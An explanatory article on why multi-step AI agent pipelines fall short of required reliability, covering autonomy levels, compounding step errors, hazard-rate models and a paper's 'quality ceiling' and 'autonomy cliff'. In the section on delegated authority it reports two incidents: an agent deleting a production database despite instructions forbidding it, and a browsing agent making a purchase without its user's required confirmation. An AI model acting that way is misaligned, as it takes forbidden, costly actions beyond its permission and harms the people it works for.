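# Reliability limits of multi-step AI agent pipelines, and what to do when more autonomy is not the answer

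## Agent pipelines and the quality asked of them

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts through tools, observes the results and decides what to do next. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. For example, an agent might read an error report, edit the faulty file, run the tests and edit the file again if they fail. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers a question and stops.

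Much of the work that companies want to give to agents is too long or too varied for one agent to do in one go, so developers join several into a pipeline. A pipeline is a set of steps, carried out by agents, ordinary programs or people, in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. This dependence makes pipelines useful but also fragile, because a mistake in an early step affects the input to every step after it.

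### A software-delivery pipeline

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a theoretical paper on how much freedom to give AI systems, uses software delivery as a worked case. Suppose a web shop wants a box where customers can type a discount code. One agent, the generator, writes the program for it. Another agent reviews the program and corrects any errors it finds. The corrected program then goes to three checks at once: one runs tests, one compares the program with the original requirements, and one looks for security holes. A gate collects the results and decides whether the change ships to customers. Azevedo follows 2,400 items through a reconstructed workflow with this structure. The paper describes its own validation as synthetic, so the case is useful for understanding how such a pipeline is organized, but it is weak evidence of how well real ones perform.

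Each of these pieces of work is a step, with an output that the next step takes in and that somebody could in principle mark right or wrong. How finely to divide the work is partly a matter of convenience. Within the single step "write the code", for example, the generator repeats a loop many times. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) defines this loop formally. At each turn the agent draws an action from a policy, a_t ~ π(a | s_t), where the state s_t holds the goal, the context so far and whatever the agent has retrieved from memory. The agent then observes the result, which changes the state for the next turn. Because the policy is a probability distribution over actions, the same request can lead to different work on different days. An analyst may count the whole loop as one step or each turn as a step, provided the success rates refer to the same unit as the count.

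A task can be long without its steps depending on one another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems. It treats this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

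A pipeline's topology is the arrangement of its steps, including which step feeds which, what runs in parallel, and where results are merged or checked. In the web shop's pipeline, the generator passes code to the reviewer, whose output goes to the three checks in parallel, and their results merge at the gate. Because all three checks work on the same reviewed code, an error the reviewer misses reaches all of them. Moving the security check ahead of the reviewer would change the topology without changing the models.

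### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Capability is whether an agent can do a task, reliability is whether it does the task every time, and autonomy is whether it may do the task unsupervised. Discussions of agents often conflate the three, but an agent can have plenty of one and little of another.

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts at a task has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 59% chance of succeeding on all five. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a customer who relies on the agent every weekday needs it to succeed all five times.

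In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times and found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but their composite reliability score rose only a little. The evidence is narrow, with 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Their definition of reliability also covers more than correctness. For instance, they measure outcome consistency on a task with success rate p̂ as (2p̂ − 1)², which equals 1 both for an agent that always succeeds, as a pipeline needs, and for one that always fails.

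One widely quoted measure is an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon therefore measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run on its own.

A model's success can vary widely among tasks of a length close to its time horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. The model lacks the capability to do the tasks it always fails, so running it again will not help. Reliability is the problem on the tasks it sometimes completes.

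Autonomy, by contrast, is how far agents may proceed without a person approving or correcting them, and someone has to decide it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, using the same model and tools each time.

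| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand: suggests searches, summarises a report the user has opened | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
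| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or an action that needs a signature | Supplies a password, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and works round every obstacle | Reads the activity log, or switches the agent off |

Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent works at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. They warn that at level 5, simple errors can compound over many steps with nobody there to intervene. But they add that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

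*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by complexity k, roughly the number of distinct steps in the work, and defines an agent's autonomy as the highest k at which its success rate still reaches a chosen threshold H. This definition describes what the agent can do reliably, whereas Feng and colleagues' describes what someone lets it do. The two are largely compatible, because a sensible developer would check the agent's limit before choosing its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test that works this way. Testers first run the agent alone. If it misses a set success threshold, they add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it passes. This identifies the least human involvement the agent needs.

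Feng and colleagues allow a user to be another AI agent. If only a person counts as a user, adding a review agent to the web shop's pipeline may well improve the code, but it doesn't change the pipeline's autonomy, because no person has looked at the work.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five-level scale and pairs higher levels with stricter controls. It also places the scale in a long line of work that began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work.

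### What the agent may commit others to

An agent can run unattended without being powerful. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that runs constantly in the background but has access only to a calculator, so it could do little harm. An agent could do more harm if it has delegated authority, which is permission to take actions that bind or affect the person or organisation it works for, such as signing, paying, publishing, deleting or shipping.

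Azevedo describes a delegation as having a principal who hands over the work, an agent who receives it, a scope of tasks the agent is allowed to perform, and a corrector who reviews the outputs and repairs some of them. In the web shop's pipeline, the generator has almost no authority because nothing it writes reaches a customer directly. The gate has a great deal of authority because a wrong decision there puts faulty code in front of every shopper.

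Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents in which agents exceeded their authority. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user. Both systems were capable according to their developers' internal tests, but neither could be held accountable for the loss. Alenezi's general rule is that agents may write and review code, but human engineers remain accountable for what goes into production.

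### Required quality

The required quality, written p_min, is the share of a pipeline's final outputs that must be correct for a given use. Because p_min depends on the use, the same pipeline, with the same error rate, can be satisfactory in one office and unusable in another.

Compare a first draft of a letter, which a person will read and mend before it goes out, with a payment that nobody can recall. A rough calculation shows how far apart the two requirements lie. Let each correct output bring a benefit b, and let each wrong one cost L. Using the agent pays on average when p × b exceeds (1 − p) × L, that is, when p is greater than L / (L + b). Suppose a good draft saves its reader 20 minutes and a bad one wastes 5. The agent is then worth having if it is right more than 20% of the time. Now suppose that an automatic payment saves one euro of clerical work, while a wrong one loses 199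 euros for good. The agent has to be right more than 99.5% of the time before it earns anything at all. (The figures are invented, and the formula treats all errors as equally bad. A use in which one error in ten thousand could ruin the company needs a separate limit on that error, whatever the average says.)

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because its user catches errors before they take effect, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. METR (2026) similarly warns that a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean all shorter tasks can be handed over, since some work, where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Reliability requirements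 in older fields of engineering are far stricter. Rabanser and colleagues quote the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Quality requirements apply to the pipeline's final output. Customers of the web shop care only whether the discount box works, not whether the generator was right at the first attempt. But developers usually know, or can more easily measure, how well each step performs, so they need a way to relate the quality of each step to the quality of the final output.

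### Ten steps at 97%

The simplest way is multiplication. If a piece of work consists of n steps, if each step is right with probability p, if the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, and if one wrong step spoils the result, then the probability that the whole run is right is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

Alenezi gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. Over 20 steps its chance of finishing without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

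Suppose a pipeline has ten dependent steps and its user requires 95% of runs to be right. Each step is done right 97% of the time, which would please most people who tried any one of them by itself. Out of a thousand runs, 970 are still correct after the first step. The second step spoils 3% of those, leaving 941, which is already below the target with eight steps to go. After five steps 859 runs are correct, and after ten only 737, so the user gets about 263 bad runs in a thousand when they could accept at most 50.

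The same calculation applies to steps that run in parallel. Running three checks at once saves time, but if the final result needs all three to be right, each is still a factor in the product.

The multiplication rule is a starting assumption that still has to be tested. It assumes that every step is equally hard and that no mistakes are repaired, although the web shop's reviewer is there to repair the generator's mistakes. Alenezi calls the independence assumption optimistic, since errors can cascade from step to step. But if errors cluster in the same few runs, more of the other runs will be error-free than the rule predicts. The 73.7% figure is therefore a first estimate, though an error of a few points either way would still leave such a pipeline far short of 95%.

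More autonomy will not close that gap, because moving the agents from level 4 to level 5 removes a person's approvals without changing the 97%. Adding human review may help, but only up to the pipeline's quality ceiling, the highest share of correct final outputs it can reach with its current models, checks and topology. If the pipeline falls short of its target, what can its designers change?

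## How errors combine over many steps

Under the multiplication rule, the ten-step pipeline succeeds 73.7% of the time, assuming that each step is equally likely to fail regardless of what came before it. Researchers have tested this assumption either by comparing an agent's success on short and long tasks or by following individual runs step by step. The comparisons across tasks seem to show that agents become more reliable as the work goes on, while the step-by-step studies seem to show that they become less reliable.

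### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord put the multiplication rule into continuous form in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

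S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is equivalent to pⁿ, with p = e^(−λ) for a step of unit length. Such an agent has a half-life of ln 2 / λ, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds on 50% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour, it succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through both hours without failing.

Ord compared this model with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes, which is close to the measured 15 given how noisy the measurements are. Exponential curves fit the results of six agents about as well as METR's own curves did, with one fewer parameter, though Ord ran no formal test of the fit.

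Under the model, tasks must be much shorter to be completed with high reliability. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The ten-step pipeline has a half-life of almost 23 steps, but its success rate falls below 95% at the second step.

People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would put their success rate below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also noted a more mundane explanation, which matters for agents too. The human curve pools people of different ability, and a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than any single exponential.

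### A hazard rate that seems to fall

Within a year Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, the standard next step up from the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape κ determines how the hazard rate, (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1), changes with length t. At κ = 1 the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard rate falls as t grows if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

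Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. Ord describes them as clustering around 0.6, with little change as models improved, and gives about 0.37 for people. The size of κ makes a considerable difference. Take three agents that all succeed on half of one-hour tasks:

| Task length | κ = 0.6, falling hazard | κ = 1, constant hazard | κ = 1.5, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 84% | 92% |
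| 30 minutes | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

A low κ raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. Pipelines that need 95% or 99% reliability are limited to the shorter tasks, so Hamilton's result means they can handle even less than a constant hazard would suggest. With a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about 3 seconds with κ = 0.6. Both estimates are doubtful because the log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

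Ord's title is a claim about how agents behave during a task, not only about curve-fitting. On this claim, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. If so, the late steps of a pipeline should be its most reliable ones.

### Errors within a run

Studies of what happens within runs have been less reassuring. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks, with lengths from 2 to 32 steps. In three of the tasks, the model receives a series of operations and has to keep account balances, track a variable through reassignments, or edit a string. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of links and must inspect each link to find the next. A simulator marks the results against the correct answers. The models range from a Llama with about one billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3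 with 671 billion, and include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All are small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

Mittal fitted several curves to each of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the geometric curve pⁿ fit best in 28. In the other eight, performance stayed steady up to some length and then dropped. So the multiplication rule often gives roughly the right shape for the decline. But in the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which Mittal takes as a sign that the chance of failure at each step rises as a run goes on.

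Falling per-step accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks that an agent makes more new errors in later steps, because the averages include runs that had already gone wrong. If an account balance is wrong at step 3 and nobody corrects it, it's still wrong at step 9. Suppose a ten-step pipeline never recovers from an error, and its hazard rate, the chance that a run that is still correct goes wrong at the next step, stays at 3%. Its per-step accuracy still falls from 97% at the first step to 74% at the tenth.

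The chain-following task gives a cleaner comparison, since under a constant hazard doubling the length should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B reached the target in 87% of runs at 8 hops, so it should have succeeded in 75% at 16 hops, but it did so in only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, when it should have fallen to 44%. The fractions suggest that each figure comes from about 15 runs, so small differences mean little. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, even did better at 16 hops than at 4, which accumulating errors can't explain. Still, the drops in the larger models are too big to be due to chance.

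One possible cause is that an agent's earlier mistakes remain in the text it is working from. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues found that standard language models erred more often when that text contained their own errors, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not. They used a synthetic task, which let them score execution step by step. Most agents now run on thinking models, so the effect may not apply to every agent.

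In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a more controlled way. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an easy task still counts as short even if an agent spends 50 actions on it. They made tasks longer by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The two models plotted throughout the paper were GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

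Success held steady or declined gently over the first extensions, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost at once on websites and later in operating systems and databases. A constant hazard can't produce this shape, because the curve pⁿ loses the most percentage points at the start and then flattens out, as does any mixture of such curves. Either the hazard rose, or each extension added more difficulty than the one before. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because one extension can add several actions and the number of actions varies by setting.

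Bad planning and forgotten instructions also accounted for a larger share of failures in long tasks. In one example, a shopping agent filters for new goods as instructed, but after browsing for a long time it adds a refurbished item to the basket. An AI model did most of the failure classification, which the authors checked against a human annotator on only 40 failed runs.

### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

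Hamilton compared different tasks. A task that takes a person four hours is not just a longer version of a one-hour task, and two tasks of the same length may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Pooling such tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even if no single task has one.

In a variant of the ten-step pipeline, nine inputs in ten are easy, and each step on them is right 99.9% of the time. The tenth input is hard, and each step on it is right only 70.9% of the time. The average is still 97% per step, and the chance of failing at each step stays constant for any given input. At the first step 3% of all runs fail, nearly all of them on hard inputs. By the tenth step most runs on hard inputs have already failed, so only 0.25% of the remaining runs fail there. Someone who saw only the pooled figures might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as a run goes on.

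In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that if a Weibull curve fitted across tasks has shape κ, the shape within each task can be κ or anything larger, given a suitable spread of difficulty. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within every task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the figure Ord quotes for real agents.

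Running the same task more than once can help separate the two explanations. With a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing one two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard falls over time, the two-hour task is easier, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in its first. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's repeated runs. Across several hundred overlapping analyses, no confidence interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, the main analysis also indicated a rising hazard for nine out of ten models, but this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

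Even this comparison assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, using chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds the next calculation. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Over 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success on the first 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the chain was 96 steps long.

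Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for Qwen3-8B. This seems to conflict with one of Mittal's conclusions, that the number of steps drives the decline and the length of the text does not. Mittal found that success fell faster when the models had less history available. But both changes could lower success, because shortening the history removes earlier work that an agent may need, whereas Zhao's longer lists added numbers that were no use for the first 24 steps.

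Zhao also measured the hazard inside the 48-step runs, meaning the chance of an error at each step in runs with no earlier errors. If the hazard had stayed level or fallen, the share of runs with all 48 answers correct would have been at least as high as the average squared chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual share was about 50 percentage points lower. This shows that errors became more frequent on at least some chains, and runs that had already failed cannot explain the increase. The steps in the second half were no harder in themselves, since the failure rate returned to that of a short chain when Zhao set them as a fresh task starting from the correct halfway value.

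These experiments tested two modest models on arithmetic and did not involve agents using tools. They show that the hazard can rise within a run, which a curve fitted across different tasks, such as Hamilton's, cannot rule out. How often this happens in office work or software development is not yet known.

### When errors cluster

Step errors are unlikely to be independent, since a hard input or a misunderstood instruction can spoil several steps of the same run. This correlation does not necessarily make long runs worse than the multiplication rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) concludes from a large experiment that it does, but the data should be judged separately from that inference.

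In one study, ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks from software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model had three attempts at each task under each of two agent designs, and 23,392 runs were completed. With the simpler design, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes. It was 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones. The decline varied greatly by type of work. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished work, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need just four to eight tool calls, so human time is a poor guide to the number of steps.

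Khanal and colleagues infer that errors are positively correlated across steps and that this correlation drives success below pⁿ. Their appendix gives a formula in which more correlation means fewer error-free runs. The sign is wrong. If each of two steps fails with probability ε, then

P(both right) = (1 − ε)² + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two errors tend to occur in the same runs. Positive correlation therefore makes an error-free run more likely, as long as the average error rate stays the same.

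The number of failed runs depends on how the errors are distributed among them. A thousand runs of the ten-step pipeline contain 10,000 steps, and at 97% accuracy 300 of those steps are wrong. If each error falls in a different run, 300 runs fail and 70% are correct, but if the errors are concentrated ten to a run, only 30 runs fail and 97% are correct. If errors are independent, 263 runs fail, which is close to the worst case. In the variant with easy and hard inputs, 89% of runs are correct. To meet the 95% requirement, the 300 errors would have to fall within 50 runs, an average of six per run.

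The experiment doesn't show a general shortfall against the multiplication rule either. Khanal and colleagues treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as about four times as long as a short one, so they predict long-task success by raising short-task success to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models beat their predictions. Mistral 24B scored 62.6% against a predicted 29.5%, while Qwen3 30B, the example the paper cites, scored 22.2% against a predicted 33.0%. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, with a factor of two, six of the ten models fell below their predictions. The result depends heavily on the factor. Measured by how long the tasks take a human, every task in the 30-minute-to-two-hour group is at least six times as long as any task in the shortest group, and with a factor of six all ten models beat their predictions.

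Khanal and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short runs and 25% of the longest runs before completing even the first subtask. They see this as a sign of correlated errors. A simpler explanation is that long tasks are harder from the start, much as Zhao's arithmetic chains were.

An exact form of the multiplication rule makes clear which of these effects matter. The probability that all n steps are right is always

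p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step is right given that every earlier step was right. No independence assumption is needed. Nothing that happens after the first error enters the product, so an agent that errs more after its own mistakes does not, for that reason alone, produce fewer error-free runs. It does produce worse failures, and it has less chance of recovering in pipelines where recovery is possible. The same holds for the cascades that led Alenezi to call independence optimistic. A rising hazard, by contrast, lowers the later factors themselves and cuts directly into the share of correct runs.

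This is also why it matters how the 97% was measured. If it is the average over all steps in complete runs, more than 73.7% of runs may succeed because errors cluster. If it is the success rate of each step when the earlier work is correct, cascading errors add to the 3%, and the share of successful runs stays at 73.7%. If a developer tested each step outside the pipeline, Zhao's results suggest that the rate may be lower when the step is part of a longer job.

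### The rule as a null model

For now, the multiplication rule is best used as a null model, a baseline to keep until measurements contradict it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-horizon reliability. Without one, a developer has to measure the pipeline directly by recording whether each run is still fully correct at a few fixed checkpoints, ideally with several runs on each input. Success above pⁿ suggests that difficulty varies between inputs, and repeated runs will show which inputs are hard. Success below pⁿ suggests that the hazard rises during the run.

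The baseline is least reliable for describing individual runs. It implies that errors are spread evenly across runs and that most bad runs contain a single error. Real runs more often either go well or fail badly. Zhao cites a count from METR's data in which repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all ended alike in 83% of cases, against about 60% if runs were independent. Faults can also start early and persist. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which the typical fault entered less than a fifth of the way through, and no response removed it. The 263 bad runs in a thousand may therefore be concentrated on certain kinds of input, and many of them may have gone too wrong for a small correction at the end to fix.

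Uncertainty about the hazard could change the forecast, but the pipeline would probably still miss its user's requirement. Suppose only the first step has a 97% success rate, and the hazard then follows a Weibull curve within the run. If the hazard rises with κ = 1.5, only 38% of ten-step runs are correct. If it falls with κ = 0.6, 89% are correct. Even with the human value of κ = 0.37, 93% are correct, which is two percentage points below what the user requires.

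## When the target is out of reach: the quality ceiling and the autonomy cliff

The forecast of 73.7% for the ten-step pipeline assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. Most real pipelines include some checking, and a designer who sees a shortfall will want to add more. Whether more checking can make up the shortfall depends on the pipeline's quality ceiling. In *Minimal Oversight*, the source of the web shop example, Azevedo shows how to calculate the ceiling and uses it to define the autonomy cliff. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on some of its assumptions.

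### Raw success and delivered quality

For each step, Azevedo keeps two success rates apart. The raw success rate is the share of an agent's outputs that are correct before anyone or anything corrects them, and delivered quality is the share that are correct afterwards. If a checker finds and repairs a fraction c of the errors (its catch rate), then

delivered quality = raw + (1 − raw) × c

The raw rate in this model is not simply the agent's skill, meaning its true chance of getting a task right. It comes from records of past work. New results arrive at a rate η and pull the recorded figure towards the true skill. Old results lose their relevance at a rate δ, which lets the figure sink back towards a starting value, zero in most of the examples. The two effects balance at

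raw = skill × η / (η + δ)

The fraction η / (η + δ), which can be called the evidence factor, is 0.833 when η = 10 and δ = 2. *What is a Delegation?*, part of the documentation for Azevedo's companion software, works through an agent with a skill of 0.80. Multiplying its skill by the evidence factor gives a raw rate of 0.667. A checker with a catch rate of 0.70 repairs 70% of the remaining errors, which raises the step's rate to 0.90.

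### How quality levels off along a chain

Each agent in a chain works on what the previous step delivered, so Azevedo multiplies the agent's skill by the previous step's delivered quality before applying the evidence factor and the checker. For the second step, a skill of 0.80 times a delivered quality of 0.90 gives an effective skill of 0.72, which the evidence factor reduces to a raw rate of 0.60. The checker repairs 70% of the remaining 40%, which raises the step's delivered quality to 0.88. The third step delivers 0.876, and later steps level off at 0.875.

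The rule for step i is

q_i = c + (1 − c) × a × q_(i−1)

where q is delivered quality, a is skill times the evidence factor, and q₀ = 1. Quality levels off because each checker repairs a fixed share of whatever is wrong, so it repairs more errors when it receives worse work. The limit is c / (1 − (1 − c)a), here 0.70 / 0.80. A user who requires 90% can have a single step of this kind, with nothing to spare, but the target fails from the second step on.

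These figures assume that the checker reviews every output. According to *Delegation Capacity*, another part of the documentation, the paper's simulator multiplies the catch rate c by the share of outputs reviewed. If the checker reviews only half of them, its effective catch rate is 0.35 and the same chain levels off at 0.62.

Azevedo defines the ceiling C_op as the highest delivered quality over all mixes of tasks. No mix can reach a target above C_op, and the mix that actually arrives may not reach even a lower one. The recursion avoids this problem by fixing one level of skill. A designer should likewise consider the ceiling for the tasks at hand.

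### The autonomy buffer

Two pipelines with the same agents and checkers can differ in how predictable their work is. When agents choose routes and tools as they go, instead of sending every item along the same route, it is harder to put review where it will be needed. Azevedo measures this unpredictability in bits as workflow entropy, H(W), summed over routes, tool calls and the timing of events. A choice whose options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on contributes −Σ p log₂ p. A fixed route therefore contributes 0 bits, an even choice between two routes contributes 1, and an even choice among four contributes 2. A choice between two routes that goes the same way 90% of the time contributes 0.47 bits.

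The autonomy buffer is what remains of the ceiling after subtracting the required quality and an allowance for this entropy:

B_eff = C_op − p_min − λH(W)

The coefficient λ is the quality lost per bit, about 0.02 in Azevedo's simulations. At that rate, a pipeline with a ceiling of 0.80 and a required quality of 0.50 has room for 15 bits, or 15 independent yes-or-no choices (32,768 equally likely paths). The autonomy cliff is the point where the buffer reaches zero.

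For the software-delivery workflow, Azevedo estimates a ceiling of 0.86 and an entropy of 2.3 bits. With a required quality of 0.75, the buffer is 0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046 = 0.064. If the user required 0.80, the buffer would shrink to 0.014, and at 0.82 it would be slightly negative.

A positive buffer does not last indefinitely, because models, tools and incoming work change. If these changes lower quality at an average rate μ, the expected time before quality first falls below the requirement is

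T_auto = B_eff / μ

Autonomy time is Azevedo's term for how long a workflow can run before a person has to intervene. With a drift of 0.012 per time unit, the software workflow could run for about 5.3 time units. The documentation for the software's monitoring functions, *intervention*, sets an alert for buffers below 0.05. Drift alone would trigger it after about 1.2 time units.

Using 5.3 as the interval for scheduling reviews is risky because it is the mean of a skewed distribution. In the model, more than half of such pipelines would fall below the requirement before that time. The formula also overestimates autonomy times by about 20% in the simulations, according to *Equation-to-Code Reference*, the documentation's guide to the formulas.

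### Why the model prescribes no delegation

Azevedo treats delegation as an optimisation problem. For each kind of task, the designer chooses a share α, between 0 and 1, to give to the agents under oversight. The aim is to minimise the burden of oversight while the average of α times the raw success rate reaches the target p_min. Suppose the raw rate is 0.667 for every kind of task and the target is 0.90. Even with α at its maximum of 1 everywhere, the average is only 0.667, so the problem has no solution. Azevedo concludes that the principal should delegate nothing under the current design.

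This constraint uses raw success, but the same reasoning applies to delivered quality. Removing a person's approvals may also lower the catch rate. In the chain above, if the catch rate c fell from 0.70 to 0.50, the ceiling would fall from 0.875 to 0.75. The pipeline, already short of its 90% target, would then miss it by 15 points.

The model's formula for dividing up work below the ceiling is less convincing, though the ceiling does not depend on it. The formula makes α proportional to raw × √(raw × (1 − raw)), which is largest at a raw rate of 0.75. Tasks that the agent gets right 99% of the time would receive less than a third of the share given to tasks it gets right 75% of the time. That is a sensible way to divide reviewers' attention, since a reviewer finds few errors in work that is nearly always right, and *What is a Delegation?* presents the formula that way. But the paper defines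 α as the share of work the agents may handle, so the formula gives agents a smaller share of the work they do most reliably.

### How sharp is the cliff?

The scheduling formula is linear, although its documentation, *Autonomy Time*, calls the cliff "a phase transition, not a gradual trade-off". In the software case, each extra bit of entropy reduces autonomy time by 1.7 units, so it falls from 5.3 to 3.7, then 2.0, then 0.3, and reaches zero partway through the fourth bit. Delivered quality drops below the requirement just as smoothly, for example from 75.1% to 74.9%.

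The only abrupt change is whether the pipeline meets its requirement, which matters when the requirement is a contract or a legal limit. When p_min is a break-even point, falling slightly below it costs little. The automatic payment agent in the earlier example earned an average of 20 cents per payment at 99.6% and would lose 20 cents at 99.4%. Wang, Bai and colleagues measured a different kind of sudden drop on lengthened tasks, where the success rate itself collapsed.

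The entropy allowance also makes the cliff less certain than it sounds. Azevedo's law for complexity is an inequality,

quality ≥ C_op − λH(W)

so it gives a floor. If the user of the software workflow requires 82%, the floor is 81.4% and the ceiling is 86%. The buffer is negative, yet actual quality could lie anywhere between those figures, including above 82%. Azevedo writes that no governance policy can sustain the target when the buffer is negative, but this does not follow from the inequality. Only a target above C_op proves that the pipeline must fail. The software applies this weaker test too: *capacity*, the documentation for its feasibility check, counts a pipeline as feasible whenever p_min is no higher than C_op, whatever the buffer.

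Even the floor is approximate, because Azevedo derives it for small changes around one way of working and has to fit λ to data. Entropy also counts harmless and consequential choices equally. An agent that picks at random between two identical servers adds one bit of entropy, while a required step that uses an unreliable tool adds none.

### Forgotten records

Because of the evidence factor, even an agent that never makes a mistake has a raw rate of 0.833, which *Delegation Capacity* gives as the ceiling. In a ten-step chain without checkers, the factor applies ten times, so this agent scores 16%.

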